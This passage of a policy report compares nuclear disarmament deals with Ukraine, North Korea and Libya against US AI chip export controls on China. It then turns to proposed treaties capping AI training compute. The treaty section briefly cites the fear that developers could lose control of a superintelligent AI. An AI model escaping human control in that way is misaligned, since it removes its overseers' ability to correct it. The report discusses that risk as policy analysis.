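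The United States then joined the talks, and the three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia. Russia would remove the highly enriched uranium, dilute it and return an equivalent amount as fuel rods for Ukraine's power reactors, minus the cost of processing. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel deliveries.

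The United States also paid for dismantling. It promised Ukraine at least $175 million under the Nunn-Lugar programme to destroy missiles, silos and bombers. At first it refused to release such aid until Ukraine's parliament ratified the relevant treaties. In June 1993 it offered to start paying once Ukraine began removing warheads from its missiles, so the work no longer had to wait for parliament.

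Splitting the exchange into stages reduced the commitment problem. If Russia had stopped sending fuel, Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads, and neither side would have lost more than one instalment. The security promise could not be split in the same way, because Ukraine would need protection long after the last warhead had left.

When Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. These promises were deliberately weak, and did not require any signatory to defend Ukraine if another attacked it. James Baker, the American secretary of state in 1992, had accepted the idea of such promises because they repeated commitments the United States had already made. His successors kept the document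 non-binding and called its promises "assurances", since "guarantees" might have implied the kind of commitment the United States gives its NATO allies.

### Denuclearisation without security

The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine by 1 June 1996, and the last missile silo covered by the START treaty was gone by 2001. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, published in 2014 for the twentieth anniversary of the Trilateral Statement, concluded that Ukraine had secured its key demands and avoided becoming an outcast like North Korea or Iran. Within weeks of its publication, Russia had seized Crimea. Ukraine called for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, but Russia's foreign minister refused to take part. In February 2022 Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

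Ukraine has not rebuilt a nuclear arsenal, even though the security assurances it most wanted in return for disarming failed. The payment had secured the removal of its warheads, and Russia had dismantled them years earlier. Ukraine had no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and in 2012 it had shipped out the last highly enriched uranium from its research institutes. It could probably build a bomb eventually, since it has uranium mines, reactors and trained engineers. But Russia might attack the work before it was finished, and Ukraine could lose the Western weapons it depends on by trying. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, but he then said it was not building nuclear weapons.

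The bargain worked for the United States, which wanted fewer nuclear-armed states, but it looks much worse for Ukraine. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia. Russia's invasion supports his view of the danger, but it does not show that Ukraine could have made the weapons usable or paid for them.

Money may also have mattered less than the size of the exchange suggests. Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet missiles too, and agreed to give them up with much less argument. Ukraine's leaders had already concluded that keeping theirs was unrealistic, so payment probably affected the terms and the speed more than the decision to give them up. Pifer names American money as one reason for the success, but thinks Washington's early preoccupation with the weapons may have led Ukraine to see them as a more valuable bargaining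 chip.

### North Korea's freeze

North Korea had a much more usable capability. Its small reactor at Yongbyon produced plutonium, and a nearby plant could separate it for bombs. By 1994 the CIA thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea had also unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing enough for roughly five more, and was building two much larger reactors. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon before former president Jimmy Carter's visit that June reopened talks.

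Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down the reactor and the separation plant, stopped building the larger reactors, and stored the fuel rods under inspection. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors. An international consortium would build the reactors by a target date of 2003, mostly with South Korean and Japanese money. The United States also promised to ease trade restrictions, move towards normal relations and give assurances against nuclear attack.

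Both governments put off the hardest steps. North Korea did not have to let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had already made until much of the first new reactor was built. It did not have to finish dismantling its old plants until both new reactors were complete.

Either side could therefore abandon the deal quickly, the United States by stopping the oil and North Korea by restarting its reactor within months. This arrangement resembles the recurring payment in the bargaining models. Volpe adds that the North Korean government briefly depended on the energy imports to survive, which gave Washington some reason to trust North Korea's promise.

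The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. In that time the Yongbyon reactor could have produced about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and the larger reactors could eventually have produced enough for dozens a year. North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which decayed beyond repair while construction was stopped. The temporary freeze thus permanently removed some capability, and it cost the United States roughly $400 million, mostly for oil.

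### Cheating or non-delivery

The promised benefits came late. Republicans critical of the deal won control of Congress within weeks of its signing, and oil shipments often fell behind schedule because Congress was slow to fund them. The United States kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002, months before the original target date for completion.

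North Korea caused some of the delay. It objected to a South Korean reactor design, and in 1996 it landed commandos in the South from a submarine. In 1998 it fired a rocket over Japan, and Japan briefly suspended its contribution in response.

In the late 1990s North Korea was also buying centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear equipment on the black market. American diplomats challenged North Korean officials about uranium enrichment in October 2002 and reported that the officials had admitted to it. North Korea denied making the admission. The consortium suspended the oil in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It separated the plutonium from the stored fuel rods and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

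People who blame North Korean cheating point out that the secret purchases began while the oil was still arriving and President Clinton was seeking better relations. The freeze covered only plutonium plants, but North Korea had promised not to enrich uranium in a 1992 declaration with the South, and the Agreed Framework committed it to carrying out that declaration. Koch and colleagues argue that Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader, would compromise only temporarily and under military threat. They criticise the United States for moving from threats to inducements once North Korea had signed.

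The other account blames the United States for not delivering what it had promised. By the late 1990s, North Korea had given up its main source of bomb material and received little in return, and it might reasonably have wanted another option in case the reactors never came. In January 2002, President George W. Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil" with Iraq and Iran. Volpe recommends that Washington keep delivering promised benefits for as long as an agreement lasts, so that the other side has no excuse to cheat.

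The dates fit both accounts, because a government that never meant to disarm would have bought centrifuges secretly, and so would one hedging against an unreliable payer. Only North Korean records could show whether the purchases would have stopped if the reactors had been on schedule.

The American response in 2002 is easier to judge. Cutting off the oil put pressure on an enrichment programme that was probably years from producing a bomb, but it also ended the inspections that kept several bombs' worth of plutonium in storage. By 2007 American intelligence officials were less sure how far the enrichment work had got. Supporters of the cut-off could argue that continuing the oil shipments would have rewarded cheating, and North Korea did show visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges in 2010. But the cut-off did not stop enrichment, and North Korea had the plutonium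 within months.

North Korea's second deal also failed. In 2007 it agreed to disable its Yongbyon plants in return for more fuel, and the next year it blew up a cooling tower, but talks then broke down over how to verify its declarations. Volpe argues that North Korea was less willing to offer assurances in 2007 than in 1994 because its programme was more advanced. Distrust after the failure of the first deal may also explain some of the change.

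### North Korea's arsenal now

According to *World nuclear forces*, the yearly survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, North Korea had probably assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and might have enough material for at least 90. Nearly all are probably the simpler, less powerful kind. North Korea has displayed several missiles that could reach the United States, but there is no public evidence that it has a working warhead for them.

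The previous year's estimate was 50 (Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). These figures depend heavily on guesses about hidden enrichment plants. Jung's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025) reported a think tank's much higher estimate and a forecast of 400 by 2040. Even on the lower figures, nobody could now buy North Korea's disarmament for about as much oil as in 1994.

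### Libya's decision in 2003

Muammar Gaddafi, who took power in Libya in 1969, tried for three decades to get a nuclear weapon. He failed to buy a finished bomb from China, Pakistan or India. Around 2001 Libya agreed to pay Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. It also received a Chinese warhead design. By the end of 2002 it had tested a few centrifuges, but without uranium in them.

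On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret negotiations with American and British officials, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In return, it would get relief from American sanctions, the return of American oil companies, and an end to its isolation, but no large cash payment.

Sanctions explain why Gaddafi wanted a deal, but not why he gave way in 2003. Libya was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. But American sanctions dated from the 1980s and United Nations sanctions from 1992, and Libya had stepped up its nuclear work in 1995 while both were in force.

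Pauly emphasises a change in how governments applied the sanctions. The UN had imposed sanctions on Libya after the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. In 1998 the United States and Britain offered to suspend the UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects, while American sanctions would remain until it gave up its weapons. Libya could then get some relief for each concession. It surrendered the suspects in 1999 and later agreed to pay each victim's family up to $10 million. Most of that money was due only as the sanctions ended, so families who had campaigned for sanctions now had a financial reason to want them lifted.

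Dick Cheney, the American vice president, and other officials attributed Libya's decision to give up its weapons to fear after the invasion of Iraq. Gaddafi's son approached British intelligence just before the invasion began in March 2003, and the threat of war probably made the talks more urgent. However, Libya had been discussing its weapons with American officials before the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Its fear of the United States increased after the attacks, yet it continued to expand its weapons programme. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, Gaddafi hesitated over a nearly finished deal, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the telephone reassuring him.

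The exposure of Libya's purchases better explains the timing. In October 2003 the CIA and British intelligence seized centrifuge equipment from the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya. They privately showed their evidence to Libya's intelligence chief, and within two weeks Libya let in a team of weapons experts, though it still hid much of the nuclear work. In November the CIA handed over a recording of Khan discussing the programme with the Libyan official in charge of it. On a second visit in December, Libyan officials admitted that they had wanted a weapon and gave up the warhead design.

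Pauly argues that the discreet handling mattered as much as the evidence, because a public accusation would have looked like preparation for war. Gaddafi's son later said the quiet approach reassured his father. The son had an obvious reason to say this rather than that his father was cornered, and most of the other testimony comes from American and British officials proud of their diplomacy.

Some scholars think Gaddafi gave up very little, because Libya lacked the expertise to make its equipment work. Pauly replies that Libyan leaders kept spending heavily and believed they were a few years from a bomb. Both points can be true, and together they help to explain why the United States and Britain offered only modest rewards for ending a programme that was still far from producing a weapon. The pressures on Libya all came within nine months, so it is impossible to separate their effects with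 confidence.

### Removal and overthrow

The first equipment left Libya for the United States by air in January 2004. By September everything Libya had acquired from Khan was out of the country, and Washington had lifted most of its sanctions. Full diplomatic relations followed in May 2006. In November 2009 Libya held back a last shipment of spent reactor fuel containing highly enriched uranium, while Gaddafi's son complained to American diplomats that relations were improving too slowly. Libya released the fuel the next month, which left it with almost nothing more to withhold.

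A revolt against Gaddafi began in February 2011. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American, British and French aircraft began bombing in March. NATO soon took over the campaign. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. Britain and Libya had signed a letter in 2006 promising not to use force against each other. The United States had given no formal written promise.

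American leaders seem to have decided to bomb Libya without weighing the 2003 bargain. The memoirs Pauly compares suggest nobody senior raised it at President Obama's main meeting on intervention. A few junior officials worried that bombing Libya might persuade countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on to preventing a massacre and supporting democracy. An assurance can therefore fail because a later government has more urgent concerns and hardly thinks about it.

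The governments that followed Gaddafi's did not revive the nuclear programme, but Libya has been too divided since 2011 for this to reveal much about its intentions. Disarmament was also incomplete, as the new authorities found chemical shells he had never declared.

### Lessons drawn in Pyongyang and Tehran

In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm the country before attacking it. North Korean state media cited Libya again after the North's nuclear test in January 2016. In 2018 John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, suggested Libya as a model for North Korea's disarmament, and North Korean officials angrily rejected the comparison. In a March 2011 speech, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping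 it to the West.

Such statements are weak evidence that the intervention in Libya changed anyone's policy. North Korea had already tested two bombs by 2009, so the intervention gave it a new justification for a choice it had already made. A government that expects to bargain also has reason to stress its distrust. Governments are more likely to reveal their real reasons in private discussions, but neither country has published records of them.

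The later behaviour of Iran and North Korea doesn't settle whether they drew a lesson from Libya either. Both governments were still willing to trade some capability. Iran signed the 2015 nuclear agreement four years after Gaddafi's death, as Pauly points out, and Kim Jong Un offered to close Yongbyon at a summit with Trump in 2019. Iran's insistence on keeping working centrifuges would have been a sensible response to Libya's experience, but Iran had made the same demand before 2011.

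### Reversibility, timing and security

| | Ukraine | North Korea | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main payment | Reactor fuel, money for dismantling, security assurances | Yearly fuel oil, two promised reactors | End of most sanctions, diplomatic relations |
| Given up | All warheads and their missiles and bombers | Use of its plutonium plants | Enrichment equipment, uranium compounds, warhead design |
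| What the target could take back | Almost nothing after 1996 | Plants and spent fuel, within months | Very little after 2004 |
| What others could take back | Security assurances, later aid | Oil and reactors | Sanctions relief, promises of safety |
| How long restraint lasted | Since 1996 | Eight years for plutonium, less for enrichment | Since 2003 |

Restraint lasted longest where the target could not easily reverse it. This benefits the payer, but it left Ukraine and Libya with no nuclear bargaining power when others attacked them. North Korea kept that power and restarted its plants when the oil shipments stopped. A government that studies all three cases has good reason to ask for a freeze and refuse removal.

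The timing of the benefits affected how much each side risked. Ukraine received fuel as it shipped warheads. Libya gave up most of its equipment before it got the largest benefits, but waited only months for sanctions relief. North Korea was supposed to wait nine years for its reactors, through at least two American presidential elections, and it postponed its most important concessions to match. With smaller and earlier exchanges, the agreement might have lasted longer, or at least it might have become clear sooner that one side did not intend to complete it.

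None of the payments dealt with the danger that made nuclear weapons attractive. Fuel rods could not protect Ukraine from Russia, nor could oil protect North Korea from the United States. In all three cases, the government the country feared most was one of those promising to leave it alone. Economic benefits may have made those promises easier to believe for a while but did not bind later leaders.

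The states that gave up the most also had the least usable capability. Ukraine could not launch its missiles on its own, and Libya had never enriched uranium in its centrifuges, while North Korea had a working reactor and had already separated plutonium. Larger or prompter payments might have prolonged North Korea's freeze. But the success of removal in Ukraine and Libya does not show that North Korea would have sold its programme outright at any price the United States was willing to pay.

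## Export controls on AI chips sold to China

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips that train and run the most capable AI systems, regardless of what China does. In the nuclear cases, one government told another what to give up, but the United States has made no such demand of China over AI. The chip controls are the main case so far of denial applied to AI.

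### Why advanced chips are hard to replace

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Very few companies can do the hardest steps in making these chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor from sitting idle. The United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, so it can stop TSMC from supplying a Chinese customer.

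Nuclear suppliers have no comparable control over centrifuges, which Kemp thought nearly any state could now build without foreign help. A 1960s centrifuge can still enrich uranium for a bomb, but a ten-year-old chip is close to useless for training a competitive AI model, so China has to match chips that improve every year.

### From the first rule to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). One of its tests was how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the bureau switched to a test based on performance density, or computing power for a given area of chip. The bureau also extended licensing to 43 countries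 to catch chips being sent to China through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The next major tightening, in December 2024, added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

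President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best, in return for 25 per cent of each sale. From January 2026 the bureau considered applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Each chip also had to pass through the United States for inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

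By 11 May the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 chips, including Nvidia's H200s and comparable chips from AMD, another American designer, to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, as WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* reports. Few of the approved chips reached mainland China, because Beijing had its own approval process, in which its planning agency reviewed each purchase. By that summer ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had each received about 10,000. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

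### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use better chips without importing them. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's newest chips and rent them over the internet to a developer in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips rented in Southeast Asia. It added that the bureau could have restricted such rentals by attaching conditions to export licences, but had not.

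The bureau closed much of this gap on 16 November 2026. The new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, a very small cluster by current standards.

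The rule applies to chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were renting above the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American. The rule also restricts the manufacture of advanced chips for Chinese designers at foreign factories.

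The legal basis for restricting remote access is open to challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

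Enforcement is also uncertain. Days before the rule appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of sending Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had said there was no evidence of such exports. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed how the new rule was written, but Commerce has to enforce it. Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if Commerce enforces the rule.

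### China's own chips

The controls have had their clearest effect on Chinese manufacturing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent in rated performance to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total of about 23 million.

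Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while half will use slower memory and the rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects these to run out in 2026. The controls will take about two years to reach their full effect because buyers anticipated them.

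If Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply to Huawei in 2028 would raise that figure only to about 11 per cent. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Huawei's chips are also weaker. Its manufacturer lacks the best lithography machines and can make circuits only about half as dense as those in Nvidia's chips. These forecasts cover one company and compare specifications. Huawei hopes to make up some of the difference by connecting thousands of weaker chips, although Epoch thinks its less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

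The shortage already seems to affect Chinese developers. According to a leaked transcript reported by Tom's Hardware, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek told investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a model and was allocated 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China made itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average, and the American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). A separate count of who owns the chips, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent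 at the end of 2025. That count leaves out smuggled chips, and neither approach would count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total computing power at the time. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

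China's rented computing power is growing faster than the rest of its supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, including 1 million rented abroad. Before the November rule, it expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented, ServerNews reported. If the rule ended all renting abroad and nothing replaced it, China would still have 6 million, more than its 2026 total. By these estimates, the rule would slow the growth of China's computing power but not shrink the total.

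Rented chips may matter disproportionately because they sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they make up a fifth of China's total but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. It also estimates that the rule would add six months to the United States' lead in computing power if Commerce enforces it. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of the total at more than a third, so these estimates can change a lot within a year.

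Chinese companies responded before the 90 days were up. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts. The start-up Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next model, and another, Moonshot AI, warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of six months. These details come from The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, which relies largely on unnamed sources. Tencent's president said publicly that the rule "sets everyone back in China", though companies also have reason to blame Washington for delays they would have had anyway.

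### How far Chinese models trail

China is years behind the United States in chips but only months behind in AI models. Across dozens of tests, its best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey by an investment writer, collects other comparisons. Several of these involve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because Chinese companies release most of their best models that way.

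| Comparison | What it measures | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's and Nvidia's best chips | Peak computing speed | About four years | Epoch AI |
| Computing power for training | Quantity available to each country's developers | About 16 to 1 | Heffernan |
| Best Chinese and American models | Combined results on dozens of tests | About six and a half months | 80,000 Hours |
| Arena rankings, March 2026 | Which of two answers users prefer | 39 points | Heffernan |
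| Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI | Cyber skills, in a joint American and British assessment | Significantly below the latest American models | Heffernan |

The 39-point Arena gap is small. It means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. But users judging everyday answers may not notice a difference in the models' ability to break into a computer network, which matters more for security. The Kimi K3 assessment is more informative about this ability, but it covers one model and one kind of skill.

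The gap between American and Chinese AI models can be smaller than the gap in chips because developers also learn from each other. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. China rejects American accusations that its developers do this improperly. If the calculation is right, Chinese developers can avoid much of the effect of chip controls through distillation, because copying a model's answers doesn't require importing chips.

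None of these comparisons shows how far behind China would be without the controls. China already trailed the United States in chips before 2022, and American companies have far more money to spend. The manufacturing evidence is better, since Huawei is short of memory and lithography machines directly because the United States and its allies refuse to sell them.

### A longer lead or a stronger rival

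Feith, in a Hudson Institute publication, credits the controls with much of the American lead and argues that Chinese chips are falling further behind. According to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia H200 Exports Boost Odds of a World*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, opposed the H200 sales because "compute is our main advantage".

Opponents say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. Nvidia said in December 2025 that three years of "overbroad export controls" had helped America's foreign competitors. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because the controls reduce its sales, but some evidence supports its claim. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in a year and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell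 below 60 per cent.

China is less independent than those deliveries suggest. Epoch reports that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. It is also unclear how much of the growth the controls caused, because Beijing was subsidising chipmakers years before 2022. *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025) reports that Beijing considered up to $70 billion in further incentives after Trump offered the H200. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to favour Huawei whatever Washington sells, and thinks the limits on chipmaking equipment will keep Huawei from meeting the demand.

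Both sides may be right about different periods. Because of the November rule, Tencent is spending its money with Chinese chipmakers, which should help them eventually. But their factories cannot keep up with existing orders, so more money will not raise output much until memory and equipment become easier to get. For the next few years, the controls probably hold China back more than they help it. Their net effect after 2030 is much harder to predict.

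The controls may also have reduced American leverage, since an offer to lift them is less attractive once China can do without American chips. On 20 November Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for H200s from China, which was trying to develop its own chips. He also thought China was probably "many years behind" in semiconductors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*. The low number of orders doesn't necessarily reflect low demand, because Beijing was limiting what its companies could buy. Those companies were also renting newer Nvidia chips abroad, so access to the newest ones is probably still valuable to them.

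### Delay without a demand

American export controls on AI chips aim to delay China's AI development by keeping its developers short of computing power. They do not require the Chinese government to do anything, so it cannot comply with them. No American rule would entitle China to more chips if it promised to limit the size of its AI models or to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

Only exporters, data-centre operators and smugglers can obey or break the chip controls. China made no promise, so a smuggled chip is evidence of weak enforcement rather than of a Chinese violation. The manufacturing figures suggest that denial reduces what a rival can build, but the controls provide little evidence about compliance. They also provide no evidence of durable restraint, because China is building AI as fast as its chips allow.

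Washington asks nothing of China in exchange for chips, so the controls have the advantage of not depending on China trusting an American promise. But a government that expects to be denied chips whatever it does has a strong reason to make its own. In Pauly's account of coercion, the target needs some assurance that complying will spare it, and Washington has offered China no such assurance about chips.

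The H200 sales were the best opportunity so far to trade chips for restraint, and there is no public sign that the United States took it. Sellers had to show that American buyers would not go short, and Chinese customers had to adopt procedures to prevent misuse of the chips. These conditions applied to particular sales and did not limit Chinese AI development. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said one purpose of the sales was to take market share from Huawei. The American government also received a share of the revenue. The trade truce that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in autumn 2025 did not cover Nvidia's best chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. After the two leaders met again in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in H200 policy.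 The two governments may have reached a private understanding, or could reach one through the dialogue on AI they have held since September.

The United States and China have shown that they will bargain over export controls when each has something the other wants. Under their 2025 truce, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In exchange, China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need.

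If the United States wanted to pay for restraint in AI, renting out chips would give it more leverage than selling them. A buyer can keep using a chip for years after relations break down, while a data centre operator can cut off a tenant at once. The November rule requires licences for large rentals but sets no criteria for granting them, so officials could in principle attach conditions about how Chinese companies develop AI. Beijing might well refuse, since its limits on H200 purchases suggest it already worries about depending on American chips.

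## Proposed agreements to limit AI development by states

Several researchers have proposed agreements that, unlike the chip controls, would require both the United States and China to accept limits on AI. Their main concern is artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. They fear that its developers might lose control of it, or that the first state to build it could dominate the others. No such agreement exists yet, so the evidence consists of draft terms, models and comparisons with older treaties.

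### A draft treaty based on denial

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The draft agreement sets a compute cap, a limit on the computing power that may be used to train an AI model or held in one place. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetical steps that chips perform.

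| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it first |
| Keeping chips together or networked | Anything above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |
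| AI research | Ban on work that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, and so about two years to reach the 10²⁴ cap. The cap is also low enough to affect ordinary commercial AI. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it.

Each member would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and register every chip in them. Members could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country. The chips would keep running existing AI models, so every member would retain latency. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could therefore break out quickly. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

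The ban on research exists because a compute cap would gradually stop working without it. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a cap. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a model that would take the 16 chips two years to produce with today's methods could be produced on them in about nine days.

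Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations, which seems feasible for the roughly 5,000 researchers they count at leading companies. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. They cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful work as one precedent for using incentives as well as penalties.

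If a country violated the limits, members would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to stop once the danger ended, and could not use the attack to overthrow a government. These terms are an assurance, but they would be hard to enforce against a great power. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, which acts by consensus, so each could probably block a finding against itself.

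The draft cites the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear plants as a precedent. Bombing a data centre could leave copies of a trained model intact elsewhere, much as that bombing left Iran's uranium unaccounted for.

The draft has no end date. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and would still face attack if it pursued superintelligence. Finke expects governments to want an easier way out, since their views of AI's risks may change quickly. He recommends four months' notice and a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising the cap. He also warns that if companies expect a cap to expire, they will spend the time preparing for a burst of development.

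### Threats of sabotage without a treaty

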